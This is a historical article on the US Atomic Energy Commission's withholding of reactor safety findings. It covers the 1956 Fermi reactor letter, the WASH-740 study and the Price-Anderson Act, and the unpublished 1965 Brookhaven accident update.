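# Suppression of Reactor Safety Dissent at the US Atomic Energy Commission

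## The Atomic Energy Commission and its two duties, 1946–1963

The United States Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the federal agency in charge of the American nuclear programme from 1947 until January 1975. It built the country's nuclear weapons. After 1954 it also had both to help private companies build nuclear power stations and to protect the public from them. Experts who studied reactor safety for the agency sometimes reached conclusions that were awkward for the officials promoting reactors, and on several occasions the AEC tried to withhold those conclusions. An early case concerned a June 1956 letter about a reactor near Detroit. Later disputes concerned an accident study that the AEC drafted in 1965 but did not publish, and letters its safety advisers wrote in 1965 and 1966.

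Two official histories describe the early years in detail. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) covers 1946 to 1962, and *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) continues to 1971. Mazuzan and Walker both worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975. They state that it did not limit their access or their conclusions, and the books are critical enough of the AEC to make that believable.

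### Two Acts, one agency

Congress created the AEC through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most of the fight over the bill was about whether the military or civilians should control nuclear technology, and Congress chose civilians. The Act made the technology a government monopoly, under which only the AEC could own fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors) or the plants that produced and used it. The Act also made information about the technology secret under a new legal category, "restricted data". Peaceful uses were a stated aim, but had a much lower priority than weapons.

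By the early 1950s utilities and equipment makers wanted to enter the nuclear power business. The hurry to develop it came mostly from the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would be the first to offer the world a working peaceful use of atomic energy, and President Eisenhower wanted a constructive use to balance the bomb. The country did not urgently need the electricity. According to Mazuzan and Walker, American demand for nuclear power looked at least a generation away.

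The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under licence. In the Act, Congress gave the AEC a dual mandate to encourage "widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy" and to regulate the new industry so as to protect public health and safety. The words "health and safety of the public" recur throughout the Act, but Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion in the legislative record of what the dangers were, and Congress left the AEC to determine them.

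Members of Congress had considered splitting the two jobs between two agencies but decided against it. Few engineers understood reactors, and two agencies would have competed for them. The technology was also so new that a separate regulator might have worked at cross-purposes with the developers. A conflict of interest seemed a minor problem by comparison. The argument was reasonable for a new industry, but the law did not provide for revisiting it once the industry matured.

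The duty to promote atomic power shaped how AEC officials approached regulation. Commissioner Willard Libby, a chemist, worried in 1955 that atomic power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Kenneth Nichols, the agency's general manager, described its regulatory concept that year as getting "into the licensee's business as little as possible". Both men were concerned about accidents, but they assumed that a bad one was very unlikely and that excessive regulation was more likely to stop nuclear power from developing.

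### Who answered to whom

| Body | What it did | Whom it answered to |
|---|---|---|
| Five commissioners | Set policy by majority vote; had the AEC's last word on licences | The president appointed them; the Joint Committee oversaw them |
| General manager | Ran the agency from day to day | The commissioners |
| Reactor development division | Developed new reactors; controlled safety research | The general manager |
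| Regulatory staff | Reviewed licence applications; drafted safety rules | The general manager until 1961, then the commissioners |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) | Outside experts who judged the safety of proposed reactors | Nobody's employees; they advised the AEC and could not grant or refuse a licence |
| Contractor-run laboratories | Research, including safety experiments | The AEC, which paid for the work |
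| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Wrote nuclear legislation; by the early 1960s authorised the whole AEC budget | Congress |

In 1964 the regulatory staff numbered 339 in an agency of about 7,000, and Walker writes that other offices saw their work as a backwater compared with weapons and reactor development. Their head, Harold Price, was a lawyer who had set up the licensing programme in 1954 and ran it through several reorganisations. In 1961 the agency removed Price's staff from the general manager's authority in an attempt to separate regulation from promotion without creating a second agency, but the same five commissioners still oversaw both.

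The reorganisation also left funding for safety research with the reactor development division. Price's reviewers had no experiments of their own, so to learn how a reactor would behave in an accident, they had to ask that division, the applicant or the manufacturer. The AEC kept the research there because it seemed a natural part of developing reactors and because doing so cut red tape. As a result, the regulators depended for evidence on people whose main job was to make reactors succeed.

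Most of the scientists worked for contractors rather than for the AEC itself. The agency had kept the wartime bomb project's practice of hiring companies and universities to run its sites. In 1952 it employed about 6,700 people directly, while its contractors employed some 135,000. Union Carbide ran the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, and groups of universities ran Argonne, near Chicago, and Brookhaven, on Long Island.

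The ACRS grew out of a committee that the AEC set up in 1947 under the physicist Edward Teller. Teller's friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. The members asked each reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that it could not happen, and then the members tried to imagine a worse one. Teller argued that industry normally learns from its mistakes, but that a single mistake with a reactor might endanger a city. The commissioners valued the committee's advice on technical questions, but they decided how to weigh safety against the programme's progress without consulting it.

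Congress oversaw the AEC's work through the Joint Committee, which had nine senators and nine representatives. The law required the AEC to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". An ordinary agency can play one congressional committee off against another, but the AEC, according to Walker, had no other committee to turn to. The Joint Committee wanted reactors to be safe, but it also wanted them built soon. In 1956 its Democratic majority thought the AEC was moving too slowly and backed a bill requiring the government to build six reactors.

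### How a light-water reactor works, and how it can fail

The light-water reactor became the standard American design, and most of the later disputes concern it. Its fuel is uranium, in ceramic pellets stacked inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy called cladding. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split, a process called fission. This releases heat and more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. Ordinary water flows between the tubes. It slows the neutrons, which makes further fission more likely, and carries off the heat that makes steam for the turbine. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps this water liquid, and the steam forms in a second loop of water. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils around the fuel and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

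A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops. Operators can easily stop the reaction by inserting control rods that absorb neutrons, and loss of the water also tends to stop it, because the water slows the neutrons down to sustain fission. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and continue to give off heat, which operators cannot switch off. This decay heat can reach about 7 per cent of full power at the moment of shutdown. A plant with a thermal output of 3,000 megawatts (MW), enough to generate roughly 1,000 MW of electricity, would still produce about 210 MW of heat just after shutdown. A 500 MW (thermal) plant, large by the standards of 1957, would produce about 35 MW. The heat falls quickly at first and then slowly, so the core needs cooling for a long time.

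This is why the loss-of-coolant accident is important. A large pipe breaks, and the hot water flashes into steam and rushes out, leaving the core dry. The cladding heats up, swells and may burst. At higher temperatures its zirconium reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle. If no water reaches the core, the fuel melts and can go through the bottom of the steel vessel that holds it.

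Designers relied on two defences against a release of radioactivity. The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) is a set of pumps, tanks and sprays meant to return water to the core before the cladding fails. The containment is the steel and concrete building around the reactor, meant to hold in any radioactivity that escapes from the fuel. In the 1950s no large power reactor had yet had an accident, so neither defence had been tested in a real one.

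### WASH-740 and the Price-Anderson Act

Insurers and manufacturers had a financial reason to ask what would happen if every barrier failed. In 1954 Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products business, warned the Joint Committee that the damage from a major accident could exceed the assets of any contractor or insurance company. By 1956 the insurance industry had organised pools that could offer just over $60 million of cover for each plant, about four times the most it had ever offered another industry. Utilities said this was not enough, and some said they would not start building without government protection.

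The AEC proposed that the government indemnify reactor owners without an upper limit, because it saw no sound basis for any particular figure. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a former insurance executive who chaired the Joint Committee, wanted a ceiling of $500 million so that colleagues worried about the budget would vote for the indemnity. His staff director, James Ramey, had suggested that figure because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion.

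At hearings in May 1956, Libby told the Joint Committee that if all the radioactivity escaped from a 100 MW (thermal) reactor, it might kill 20 to 50 people and do $50 million to $200 million of damage. The next month the AEC sent revised figures, which showed that damage might reach $600 million for a plant of 100 MW (electrical), which it converted to 400 MW (thermal). Anderson took Libby's numbers as a sign that his own ceiling was about right. The bill stalled that summer in a quarrel over public and private power.

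The AEC meanwhile had Brookhaven National Laboratory make a fuller study of the worst that could happen, which it published in March 1957 as WASH-740. WASH-740 considered three accidents at a reactor of about 500 MW (thermal), some 30 miles from a city of a million people. In the mildest, the containment held and nobody died. In the worst, half of the core's radioactive products escaped as fine particles in unfavourable weather, and the containment stopped none of them. WASH-740 estimated that this accident would cause 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

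These numbers were meant as an upper limit. The study did not explain how half the core's radioactivity could get into the air in that form, and it relied on data from bomb fallout for the behaviour of the cloud. It also lacked a proper calculation of how probable such an accident was, according to a short reference entry, Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. Instead, it gave expert guesses ranging from one chance in a hundred thousand to one in a billion per reactor per year. Still, the worst case was more than ten times the damage that the AEC had reported to Congress nine months earlier for a reactor four-fifths the size. Much of that gap must come from the assumptions. Both the gap and the wide range of guesses show how little anyone knew about such accidents.

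Congress still passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, with Anderson's ceiling on liability. Reactor owners had to carry private insurance, and the government added $500 million. The ceiling was $560 million per accident, 8 per cent of the property damage in WASH-740's worst case. Chet Holifield, a California congressman on the Joint Committee and otherwise a firm supporter of nuclear power, had dissented from the 1956 version of the bill. He argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk, the public should not carry it either until engineers had more operating experience at remote sites.

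The AEC deserves credit for publishing WASH-740. It probably helped that an alarming study also served the agency's promotional side in 1957, since the case for the indemnity rested entirely on the possibility of a catastrophe.

### Secrecy without classification

"Restricted data" was a formal classification, meant mainly to protect weapons information. Readers needed a security clearance, and disclosure could be a crime. After 1954 the AEC released reactor information so that industry could use it, and civilian reactor work was largely unclassified.

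The AEC kept most safety papers from the public simply because it regarded them as internal. In 1956 it opened a Public Document Room in Washington where anyone could read licence applications and hearing records, but not the regulatory staff's safety analyses or the reports of the ACRS. Staff met applicants in private, and the AEC did not release the minutes. Mazuzan and Walker call this "semisecrecy".

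A company first obtained a construction permit and then, some years later, an operating licence. Citizens could ask for a public hearing on the permit, but they had almost no information on which to base a request until the AEC had issued the permit.

### The Fermi letter, 1956

Walker Cisler, the president of Detroit Edison, led a group of companies that wanted to build a 100 MW (electrical) power station at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. They named it after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The design was a fast breeder. Unlike a light-water reactor, it had no moderator, would make at least as much new fuel (plutonium) as it consumed, and was cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

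The only comparable American reactor was EBR-I, a small experimental breeder in Idaho. On 29 November 1955, scientists were running a test they knew might melt some fuel. An operator used the slow shutdown mechanism when the chief scientist wanted the fast one, and within about two seconds part of the core had melted. Under some conditions, EBR-I's power tended to rise as the core got hotter, whereas designers want it to fall. The following summer, the ACRS did not think anyone had clearly established the cause. Analysts later blamed fuel rods that bowed in the heat.

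The committee met on the Fermi application on 3 June 1956, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, wrote to the general manager three days later. The members knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but they found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that it could run at Lagoona Beach without public hazard. They could not rule out that the new design would share EBR-I's instability. They also lacked enough evidence that the containment would hold if the core melted and the fuel fell together in a way that restarted the chain reaction. They doubted that answers would come before the planned start-up unless the AEC expanded its own breeder research. McCullough praised the companies for risking their capital and warned them not to be so bold "as to risk the health and safety of the public".

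All the members agreed to the letter, though some were more pessimistic than others. Harvey Brooks of Harvard, who led the subcommittee on the project, was about 95 per cent confident that experiments would settle the matter, and reported that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50 per cent. The lack of a prototype worried him most. He wrote that new machines always produce surprises, and that it is better to discover them in a prototype. He also thought that the committee should take the most cautious view, and that the commissioners should then decide what chance of an accident they would accept.

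The letter came to light through two slips in a budget hearing. On 28 June, a House subcommittee criticized the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, for slow progress. He replied that he would attend the Fermi plant's groundbreaking on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to permit the plant. The next day, Commissioner Thomas Murray asked the same subcommittee to restore money for reactor research and read out the ACRS's conclusions to show why the AEC needed it. Murray also went to Senator Anderson because he feared that the AEC meant to ignore the warning.

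Anderson asked for the letter. The commissioners discussed the request on 11 July, in Murray's absence, and recorded several reasons for their reluctance. They said that the application was still under review, that companies expected confidentiality, and that advisers would lose their independence if their advice became public. They also said the letter would mislead readers who did not know how the staff and committee argued such matters out. Nobody cited national security. The AEC sent the letter with a request that the Joint Committee treat it as "administratively confidential", but Anderson returned it and insisted on a copy without conditions. Michigan's governor, G. Mennen Williams, also asked for the letter. The AEC refused and offered him the public documents and a meeting.

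On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for the permit. Price's staff agreed with the ACRS that nobody could yet vouch for the reactor, but argued that the problems looked solvable, that the company had now promised many of the experiments the committee wanted, and that the AEC could still refuse an operating licence. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the commission was doing something "that we ordinarily would not do". Murray, who cast the only vote against, asked that the press release mention the split, but his colleagues declined.

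On engineering grounds, the AEC's decision was less scandalous than it was later made out to be. McCullough told his committee a week later that he did not think the AEC had gone against the committee's advice, since the AEC had tied the project to further research. The objectors also had mixed motives. Murray and Strauss were old enemies, the Democrats had just lost the vote on government-built reactors, and it was an election year. Three unions, including the United Automobile Workers, petitioned against the permit on 31 August. They favoured public over private power, and an internal memo advised the car workers' leader, Walter Reuther, that the time was "ripe to expose" the AEC. These points do not answer the complaint about secrecy. Reuther said he wanted a hearing at which experts would lay out the facts. The AEC had made its decision without a hearing and had withheld its own experts'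 assessment from the state where the reactor would stand.

The unions got their hearing only after the AEC had issued the permit, and the AEC upheld the permit in 1959. A federal appeals court struck it down the next year. In June 1961 the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, 7–2, holding that the AEC could issue a construction permit and postpone its definitive safety finding until the company applied to operate the plant. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting, objected that the millions spent by then would favor the applicant.

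Anderson and Holifield both called in August 1956 for separating the AEC's promotional and regulatory work, which did not happen for another eighteen years. They did get a narrower reform into the 1957 Price-Anderson indemnity act. It made the ACRS a statutory body, required it to review every power reactor application, and required the AEC to publish the committee's recommendations and hold a public hearing on each construction permit. The duty to publish covered the committee's reports on particular plants but not accident studies that the AEC commissioned from its laboratories.

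## The 1965 accident study that was not published

Between July 1964 and June 1965, scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory worked out how bad an accident could be at the much larger reactors that utilities had begun to order. The AEC had published Brookhaven's first such study, WASH-740, in 1957, but it did not publish the second. Chet Holifield, who had asked for the new study at a Joint Committee hearing, received a two-page letter that contained no damage figures. A commissioner eventually told a citizen who had requested a copy that no new report existed. Walker gives the fullest account, drawing on minutes of the meetings and attendees' memoranda.

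### A question about insurance

The study began with a deadline in the Price-Anderson Act, which let the AEC offer government indemnity only to reactors it licensed before 1 August 1967. In 1963 the Jersey Central Power and Light Company, which was about to order a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, pointed out that it would have a construction permit by that date but probably not an operating licence. The AEC asked Congress for a short amendment that would make a construction permit sufficient.

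The coal industry saw an opportunity. Coal producers, railroads and the mineworkers' union had formed the National Coal Policy Conference in 1959, partly to fight federal subsidies for competing fuels. In March 1964 John Saylor, a congressman from the Pennsylvania coalfields, introduced a rival bill that would have denied cover to any plant without an operating licence by the deadline. Saylor argued that taxpayers had no reason to insure nuclear plants, since the nuclear industry and the AEC both insisted that the plants were safe.

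Holifield defended the AEC's amendment, though he had opposed the original indemnity and still had doubts about it. At the hearing he asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update the Brookhaven study before seeking a longer extension. James Ramey, the Joint Committee's former staff director and by then an AEC commissioner, answered for the agency, "Yes, sir." Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, calls the request "a major mistake" because larger reactors were bound to give worse results.

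The AEC gave the job to its regulatory staff under Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, who had also led the AEC's side of the 1957 study. Beck was a physicist who had worked on uranium enrichment during World War II and later set up the country's first university research reactor, in North Carolina. Kenneth Downes, a mechanical engineer, resumed his 1957 role at Brookhaven and assembled ten scientists. Beck recruited a steering committee of about ten people, mostly from the AEC's divisions. In July 1964, Brookhaven agreed to try to finish in three months.

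The steering committee first met on 5 August, before any results had been calculated. According to Walker, its members wanted "a maximum degree of objectivity", but also wanted to avoid "over-pessimism", which might turn the public against nuclear energy, and "under-pessimism", which might look like a whitewash. Some members expected good news because engineers had seven more years of experience with reactors and designers had added what the AEC called engineered safety features, such as emergency cooling. But plants had also grown larger. A plant of the size assumed in WASH-740 produced 100–200 MW of electricity, while Oyster Creek would produce 515 MW, and a larger core holds more radioactive material.

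### What Brookhaven calculated

Brookhaven's scientists decided early on not to estimate the probability of an accident, because they lacked the expertise and the data. They also decided not to assume that any safety equipment would work. These decisions shaped the rest of the study. Downes reminded the steering committee that it had asked for the worst imaginable accident, which he defined as "the most pessimistic ... that cannot be shown false". Pessimistic assumptions therefore stayed in the calculation unless someone proved them impossible.

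Downes warned that the rule would give "very horrible" results at the new plant sizes. One early estimate was that an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people. Brookhaven soon decided to leave deaths and injuries out of its drafts because its scientists thought the casualty numbers were too uncertain and were sure they would provoke a highly emotional reaction. Brookhaven itself therefore withheld the most alarming figure, some months before the commissioners heard about the study's problems.

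AEC officials replied that a study that left out probabilities and safety equipment was not worth doing. They pointed to recent experiments and design improvements that might give a more hopeful answer. Downes considered these unproven, insignificant or liable to fail. He accepted that the radioactivity would stay inside if the containment held, but he thought a breach entirely conceivable. David Okrent, representing the ACRS, complained that his colleagues were "unhappy with the catastrophic results" and secretly hoped that another group would supply optimistic probabilities. Beck agreed that nobody could ignore the results "just because they were not pleasant".

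Downes set out the full model on 16 December 1964. In it, the core of a plant producing 1,000 MW of electricity melts and falls to the bottom of the reactor vessel, where the temperature passes 800°C within three hours. The safety systems fail, and the containment has a large hole. He said such an accident could spread radioactivity over an area the size of Pennsylvania. The table lists the resulting figures alongside those of 1957.

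| | WASH-740, 1957 | The 1965 update |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor assumed | 500 MW (thermal) | 1,000 MW (electrical), or roughly 3,000 MW (thermal) |
| Deaths in the worst case | 3,400 | Up to 45,000, an early estimate that Brookhaven left out of the drafts |
| Property damage | $7 billion | $17 billion |
| Land seriously contaminated | Up to 150,000 square miles (about 390,000 square kilometres) | 10,000–100,000 square kilometres |
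| Chance of a catastrophe, per reactor per year | Expert guesses from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion | At most 1 in 500 from operating records; far smaller by expert judgement |

The 1957 area comes from Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter. It is larger than the area in the update, so the two studies presumably counted different levels of contamination. The new reactor had about six times the power of the old one, and so roughly six times the radioactivity, but estimated deaths rose thirteenfold and property damage only about two and a half times. At the December meeting, Brookhaven's experts had spoken of consequences forty to a hundred times worse than in 1957. Some of this unevenness is to be expected, because radiation kills quickly only above a threshold dose, so deaths need not rise in proportion to the amount released. Still, the spread suggests that these numbers were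 provisional and should not be quoted as the findings of a finished study.

### Why both good and bad numbers were unwelcome

The strongest resistance came from the reactor development division. Stanley Szawlewicz, who headed its research and development branch, wrote to colleagues in November 1964 that opponents of reactor sites, "including the coal lobby", would quote the worst case and ignore every statement about how unlikely it was. He proposed studying milder accidents instead, which he described as "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards".

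William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety work at the Oak Ridge laboratory, had a more technical complaint. Oak Ridge had run experiments on how much radioactive material escapes from a damaged reactor, and Cottrell believed the results would greatly reduce Brookhaven's estimates. He told Downes he was "singularly disappointed" to find them missing. He also thought people would misread the study and that it would damage the prospects of nuclear science. Later that month, staff from the division and safety experts from Oak Ridge and the Idaho test station agreed informally to press the steering committee to move the assumptions in a more "reasonable direction" and to look for data that would make the results less severe.

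Downes said in December that he knew of no data, even from new experiments, that made a substantial difference. The idea of assuming a milder accident was not seriously considered. Walker suggests that it may have been contradictory, since the study's purpose was to find an upper limit. Assuming a milder accident would also have been an obvious departure from the 1957 method.

A study with milder assumptions would not have solved the AEC's problem either. If Brookhaven had assumed that the safety systems or the containment worked, it would have found that almost no radioactivity left the site. The public would then hardly have needed $500 million of government indemnity, as the coal lobby had long argued. The AEC and the industry regarded the indemnity as essential. They needed a hypothetical accident severe enough to justify the Price-Anderson Act, but they did not want to publish a description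 of it. Publishing one had been easier in 1957, when few people were paying attention. By late 1964 the AEC had been through public fights over proposed plants in New York City and on the California coast. Opponents had rarely used WASH-740, but officials expected them to use its successor.

At the December meeting, Beck proposed getting round the problem by having Brookhaven write two reports. The first, of fifteen to twenty pages, would say that the consequences were worse than estimated in 1957, but not how much worse. It would refer to a second, detailed report, which would appear several months later and would not connect its calculations to liability. By then, Congress would presumably have dealt with the Price-Anderson Act. Beck told the meeting that if the first report said there was "no reason to lower the consequences", Congress would probably extend the act. He denied that he wanted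 to hide anything, and he did intend both reports to be public. Some of those present seemed uneasy, but they agreed to try it.

### The one-in-500 estimate

Beck also needed the probabilities that Brookhaven had refused to supply. He turned to the Planning Research Corporation, which was already developing methods of estimating such probabilities for other AEC projects. The firm examined the record of American nuclear plants of various types, which had together run for about 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). According to Walker, it concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was at most 1 in 500 per reactor-year.

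This matches the standard calculation for an event that has not yet happened. Suppose that every reactor has the same chance, r, of a catastrophe in any year. The chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without one is then (1 − r) multiplied by itself 1,500 times, which is very close to e^(−1,500r). The higher r is, the luckier a clean record would have to be. The 95 per cent limit is the value of r at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

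e^(−1,500r) = 0.05, so 1,500r ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/1,500 = 1/500.

The result depends only on the length of the record. A perfectly safe reactor design with 1,500 clean years would get the same upper limit as a fairly dangerous design that had been lucky. The firm understood this and said it believed the real chance was smaller, but it had no data to show how much smaller. It wrote that if the figure really were as high as 1 in 500, "there would be serious reservations about the safety of nuclear reactors".

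The reservations are easy to understand when the figure is applied to many reactors. The United States later had about 100, and at the limit of 1 in 500 per reactor-year, a fleet of that size would have a catastrophe every five years on average. Wellock calculates two a year for 1,000 reactors. To lower the limit to one in a million by the same method, the AEC would have needed three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, which is 30,000 years of operation for 100 reactors. The limit could also have been too low for the large power reactors on order, because the 1,500 reactor-years came from a mixture of plants and nobody knew how well those plants represented the new ones.

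A second estimate, which combined expert judgement, component failure data and diagrams of how the systems fitted together, put the risk far lower. Walker says that a draft Beck wrote in January 1965 put the chance of a disaster perhaps as low as one in a billion per reactor-year (10⁻⁹). Wellock gives a range from 10⁻⁸ (one in a hundred million) to 10⁻¹⁶. A chance of 10⁻¹⁶ would mean one accident in ten million billion years of reactor operation, about 700,000 times the age of the universe. Walker's figure lies within Wellock's range, close to its cautious end. Perhaps Beck quoted a figure from that end because the other was too extreme to use.

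According to Wellock, the regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless, and it is hard to disagree. He points out that even at the pessimistic end of the judgement-based range, a reactor running since the time of the dinosaurs might have had a single accident. The two ends of that range differed by a factor of a hundred million, compared with ten thousand for the guesses in WASH-740, so on this evidence the experts had become less precise since 1957. Nobody could check these reassuring estimates, which rested mostly on opinion, against an operating record. The AEC's other estimate was based on evidence but ruled out very little.

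Beck's draft argued that the danger had fallen since 1957 because of better understanding and equipment, and it called the likelihood of an accident that endangered the public "exceedingly low". But it also said that plants had reported hundreds of minor incidents in seven years, and that in several cases cracks and corrosion in vessels, pipes, valves and control rods could have led to serious accidents.

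### From two reports to a two-page letter

Brookhaven finished its own draft in late January 1965. The draft explained the assumptions and described how a catastrophe could happen, but gave no figure for the damage. The scientists wrote that they had found "no reason to believe" that the damage would be less than estimated in 1957, and that "conceivably the damages could be substantially greater". Walker calls this understated to the point of being misleading, because the same team was projecting $17 billion in damage for the separate, later document.

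Beck then showed both drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the nuclear industry's main association. Officials in the reactor development division and at Brookhaven hoped the industry experts would know of something that would soften the results. The experts questioned the assumptions at length but offered nothing that did. Their chairman, Harold Vann, asked whether the study meant that nobody should build more reactors. Downes said it meant instead that "complete reliance must be placed on engineered safeguards". This answer was awkward because it made public safety depend on equipment that had never been tested in a real accident.

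The Forum's committee wanted the AEC to reduce the study to a few phrases saying that the effects of a total failure would be "considerably worse" than estimated in 1957. Beck thought too many people already knew about the work for this to succeed. Commissioner John Palfrey had mentioned it in a speech to the Forum's annual conference in December. Vann persisted, asking in a letter of 25 February what purpose a report could serve if its assumptions "depart so far from reality as to make the analytical results meaningless". He proposed that other experts re-examine the drafts while the AEC sent the Joint Committee a short note saying the update was incomplete. At a meeting of the American Nuclear Society that month, many delegates went further and urged the AEC to drop the study, complaining that people usually quoted WASH-740 out of context.

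The five commissioners heard about the problem only on 17 March, when the drafts were largely complete. They did not want to release the worst-case figures and leaned towards Vann's short letter. Beck drafted one for them.

Palfrey had second thoughts, and on 25 March he urged his colleagues to publish. He was a lawyer who had worked on the AEC's legal staff in the 1940s and had helped direct an influential 1956 study for the Forum on why the industry needed an indemnity. The AEC was considering whether to license reactors inside cities, on the grounds that the safety equipment was reliable, while telling Congress that the industry still needed Price-Anderson. Palfrey said that this amounted to calling the risk of catastrophe "small enough to impose on large populations" but too big for the companies that made and ran the reactors. If the AEC also delayed, recast or withheld the Brookhaven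 reports, he wrote, "we will look still worse".

Palfrey's memorandum led to a delay. On 21 April Beck told the steering committee that the commissioners were choosing between two packages. The "Long Form" contained the full drafts, Beck's on probability and Brookhaven's on consequences. The "Short Form" contained the letter Beck had drafted for the AEC and a brief letter from Brookhaven summarising its findings. Neither package included the damage figures, so by then even the Long Form would have kept the $17 billion figure from Congress.

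In June the commissioners rejected both and decided to send only a slightly revised version of Beck's letter. This removed Brookhaven's scientists from the correspondence, so the Joint Committee would hear about the study only from the AEC. Before the letter was sent, Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the AEC, discussed it with Holifield, who had asked for the study, and showed him a draft. Holifield endorsed it.

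The final approval was routine. A "Letter to Congressman Chet Holifield re Brookhaven Report" was the third of fifteen items at the commissioners' meeting on the morning of 18 June 1965, according to notes reproduced in *Journal of Glenn T. Seaborg* (Seaborg, 1989). The commissioners approved it with one change on the second page and agreed that two trade associations, including the Forum, should hear about it before it went out that day. The notes list four commissioners as present, but not Palfrey. Seaborg's diary entry for the day does not mention the letter and instead covers a disputed power line at Stanford, a possible presidential visit to Berkeley and a Cabinet meeting on Vietnam.

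The letter to Holifield stressed that a catastrophe was improbable, though it added that the AEC could not call the likelihood "nonexistent". It conceded that the damage could be "substantially more" than in WASH-740. Seaborg concluded that these two points "do not decrease but rather accentuate the need for Price-Anderson extension". The AEC included the one conclusion that helped its case before Congress and left out the evidence behind it.

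### The magazine, the coal lobby and David Pesonen

By then the AEC was also trying to keep the drafts' existence secret. Ramey learned that reporters from *Nucleonics*, a trade magazine, "had trapped" Brookhaven scientists into admitting that there was a study. He telephoned the editors and persuaded them, in the words of the AEC's minutes, "not to publish anything regarding the report". On 23 June Beck wrote to the steering committee that it had taken "a long series of complicated maneuvers and negotiations" to reach a document that all the responsible parties could accept. He also wrote that the update had "not in fact, been completed", though this was only because the AEC had decided not to complete it.

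In the spring of 1965 the AEC reached an unwritten understanding with the coal lobby, the group that officials feared most. Coal companies would stop attacking nuclear plants over safety, and AEC representatives would stop attacking coal-fired plants over air pollution. Palfrey said in May that nobody would gain if the two industries attacked each other, with one "crying pollution of the air" and the other crying subsidy and catastrophe. Walker could not establish whether the AEC made this bargain with the Brookhaven study in mind, but it certainly helped. At the Price-Anderson hearings in June, the coal industry's witnesses mentioned the study only once, in passing. The arrangement is also troubling apart from the study, because an agency with a duty to protect the public agreed to keep quiet about air pollution in exchange for silence about reactor safety.

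David Pesonen had led the campaign against a proposed reactor at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco, which the utility had dropped in October 1964. In August 1965 he asked Palfrey for the study Palfrey had mentioned in his December speech. Palfrey sent him Seaborg's letter to Holifield. Pesonen replied that this was "not entirely responsive" to his request, and that the letter gave the impression that an update had been completed. On 8 October Palfrey conceded that the AEC had gone back over the 1957 work, but told Pesonen that "no new report is in existence or contemplated".

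Ten days later, Pesonen accused the AEC in *The Nation* of having "abandoned or suppressed" a major piece of research for the sake of public relations and the Price-Anderson extension. He did not have the drafts and built his case from the 1957 report, the industry's published objections and Palfrey's evasions. His guess about the motives was close to what the AEC's files later showed. The AEC answered the inquiries that followed by repeating what Palfrey had told Pesonen.

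### The renewal of the Price-Anderson Act

Congress extended the Act that summer. The AEC had told the Joint Committee in March that the indemnity was still necessary and that every industry representative it had consulted agreed. At the June hearings, Holifield pressed the private insurers to raise their cover for each plant from $60 million to $100 million, as a sign of growing confidence. They offered another $14 million, saying their reserves could not support more against "possible catastrophic incidents", and promised only to try to reach $100 million within ten years.

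The coal industry kept to its understanding and argued about money and law. Brice O'Brien, a lawyer for the National Coal Association, objected that the Act stopped accident victims from suing the companies for more than the ceiling. The AEC replied that victims of a very large accident could appeal to Congress for more. In August the Joint Committee unanimously recommended a ten-year extension, and Congress passed it by a large majority. The ceiling stayed at $560 million per accident, and the government's share was to fall as private insurance grew.

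That ceiling was about 3 per cent of the damage that Brookhaven had estimated. O'Brien's argument was about what would happen above the ceiling, so the $17 billion figure was relevant to the bill, but members voted without it. The figure might not have changed many votes, because WASH-740's worst case, already public, was also far above the ceiling, and Congress had passed the original Act with little debate. In 1966 Congress did deal with another weakness, which the AEC had pointed out. Under the original Act, victims might have had to prove in state courts that somebody had been negligent. The amended law required plant owners to give up lack of negligence as a defence after a serious accident.

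### Was it suppression?

Historians and critics describe the AEC's conduct differently. Nuclear Monitor says the AEC "covered up these results for 8 years" because it feared public opposition to new licences. Wellock writes that the update "was not released to the public, but it was not secret". This is fair in that nobody classified it and many people in the industry knew of it. Walker calls the AEC's decision to "suppress" the worst-case estimates understandable and probably inevitable, but also "inept as well as ill-advised".

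The AEC's best defence is that the study was not good enough to publish. Vann and Cottrell argued, with some justification, that its assumptions were unrealistic. Brookhaven assumed that every barrier failed, sometimes without explaining how, and did not account for Oak Ridge's measurements of how much radioactivity would escape. A reader who saw "45,000 deaths" in a newspaper would have learned nothing about the likelihood of such an accident. But the AEC had published WASH-740 on much the same assumptions, at a time when an alarming number helped to win the indemnity. If the method was acceptable in 1957, the AEC needed a better reason to reject it in 1965 than the larger numbers it produced. The AEC could also have printed Cottrell's objections next to Brookhaven's results.

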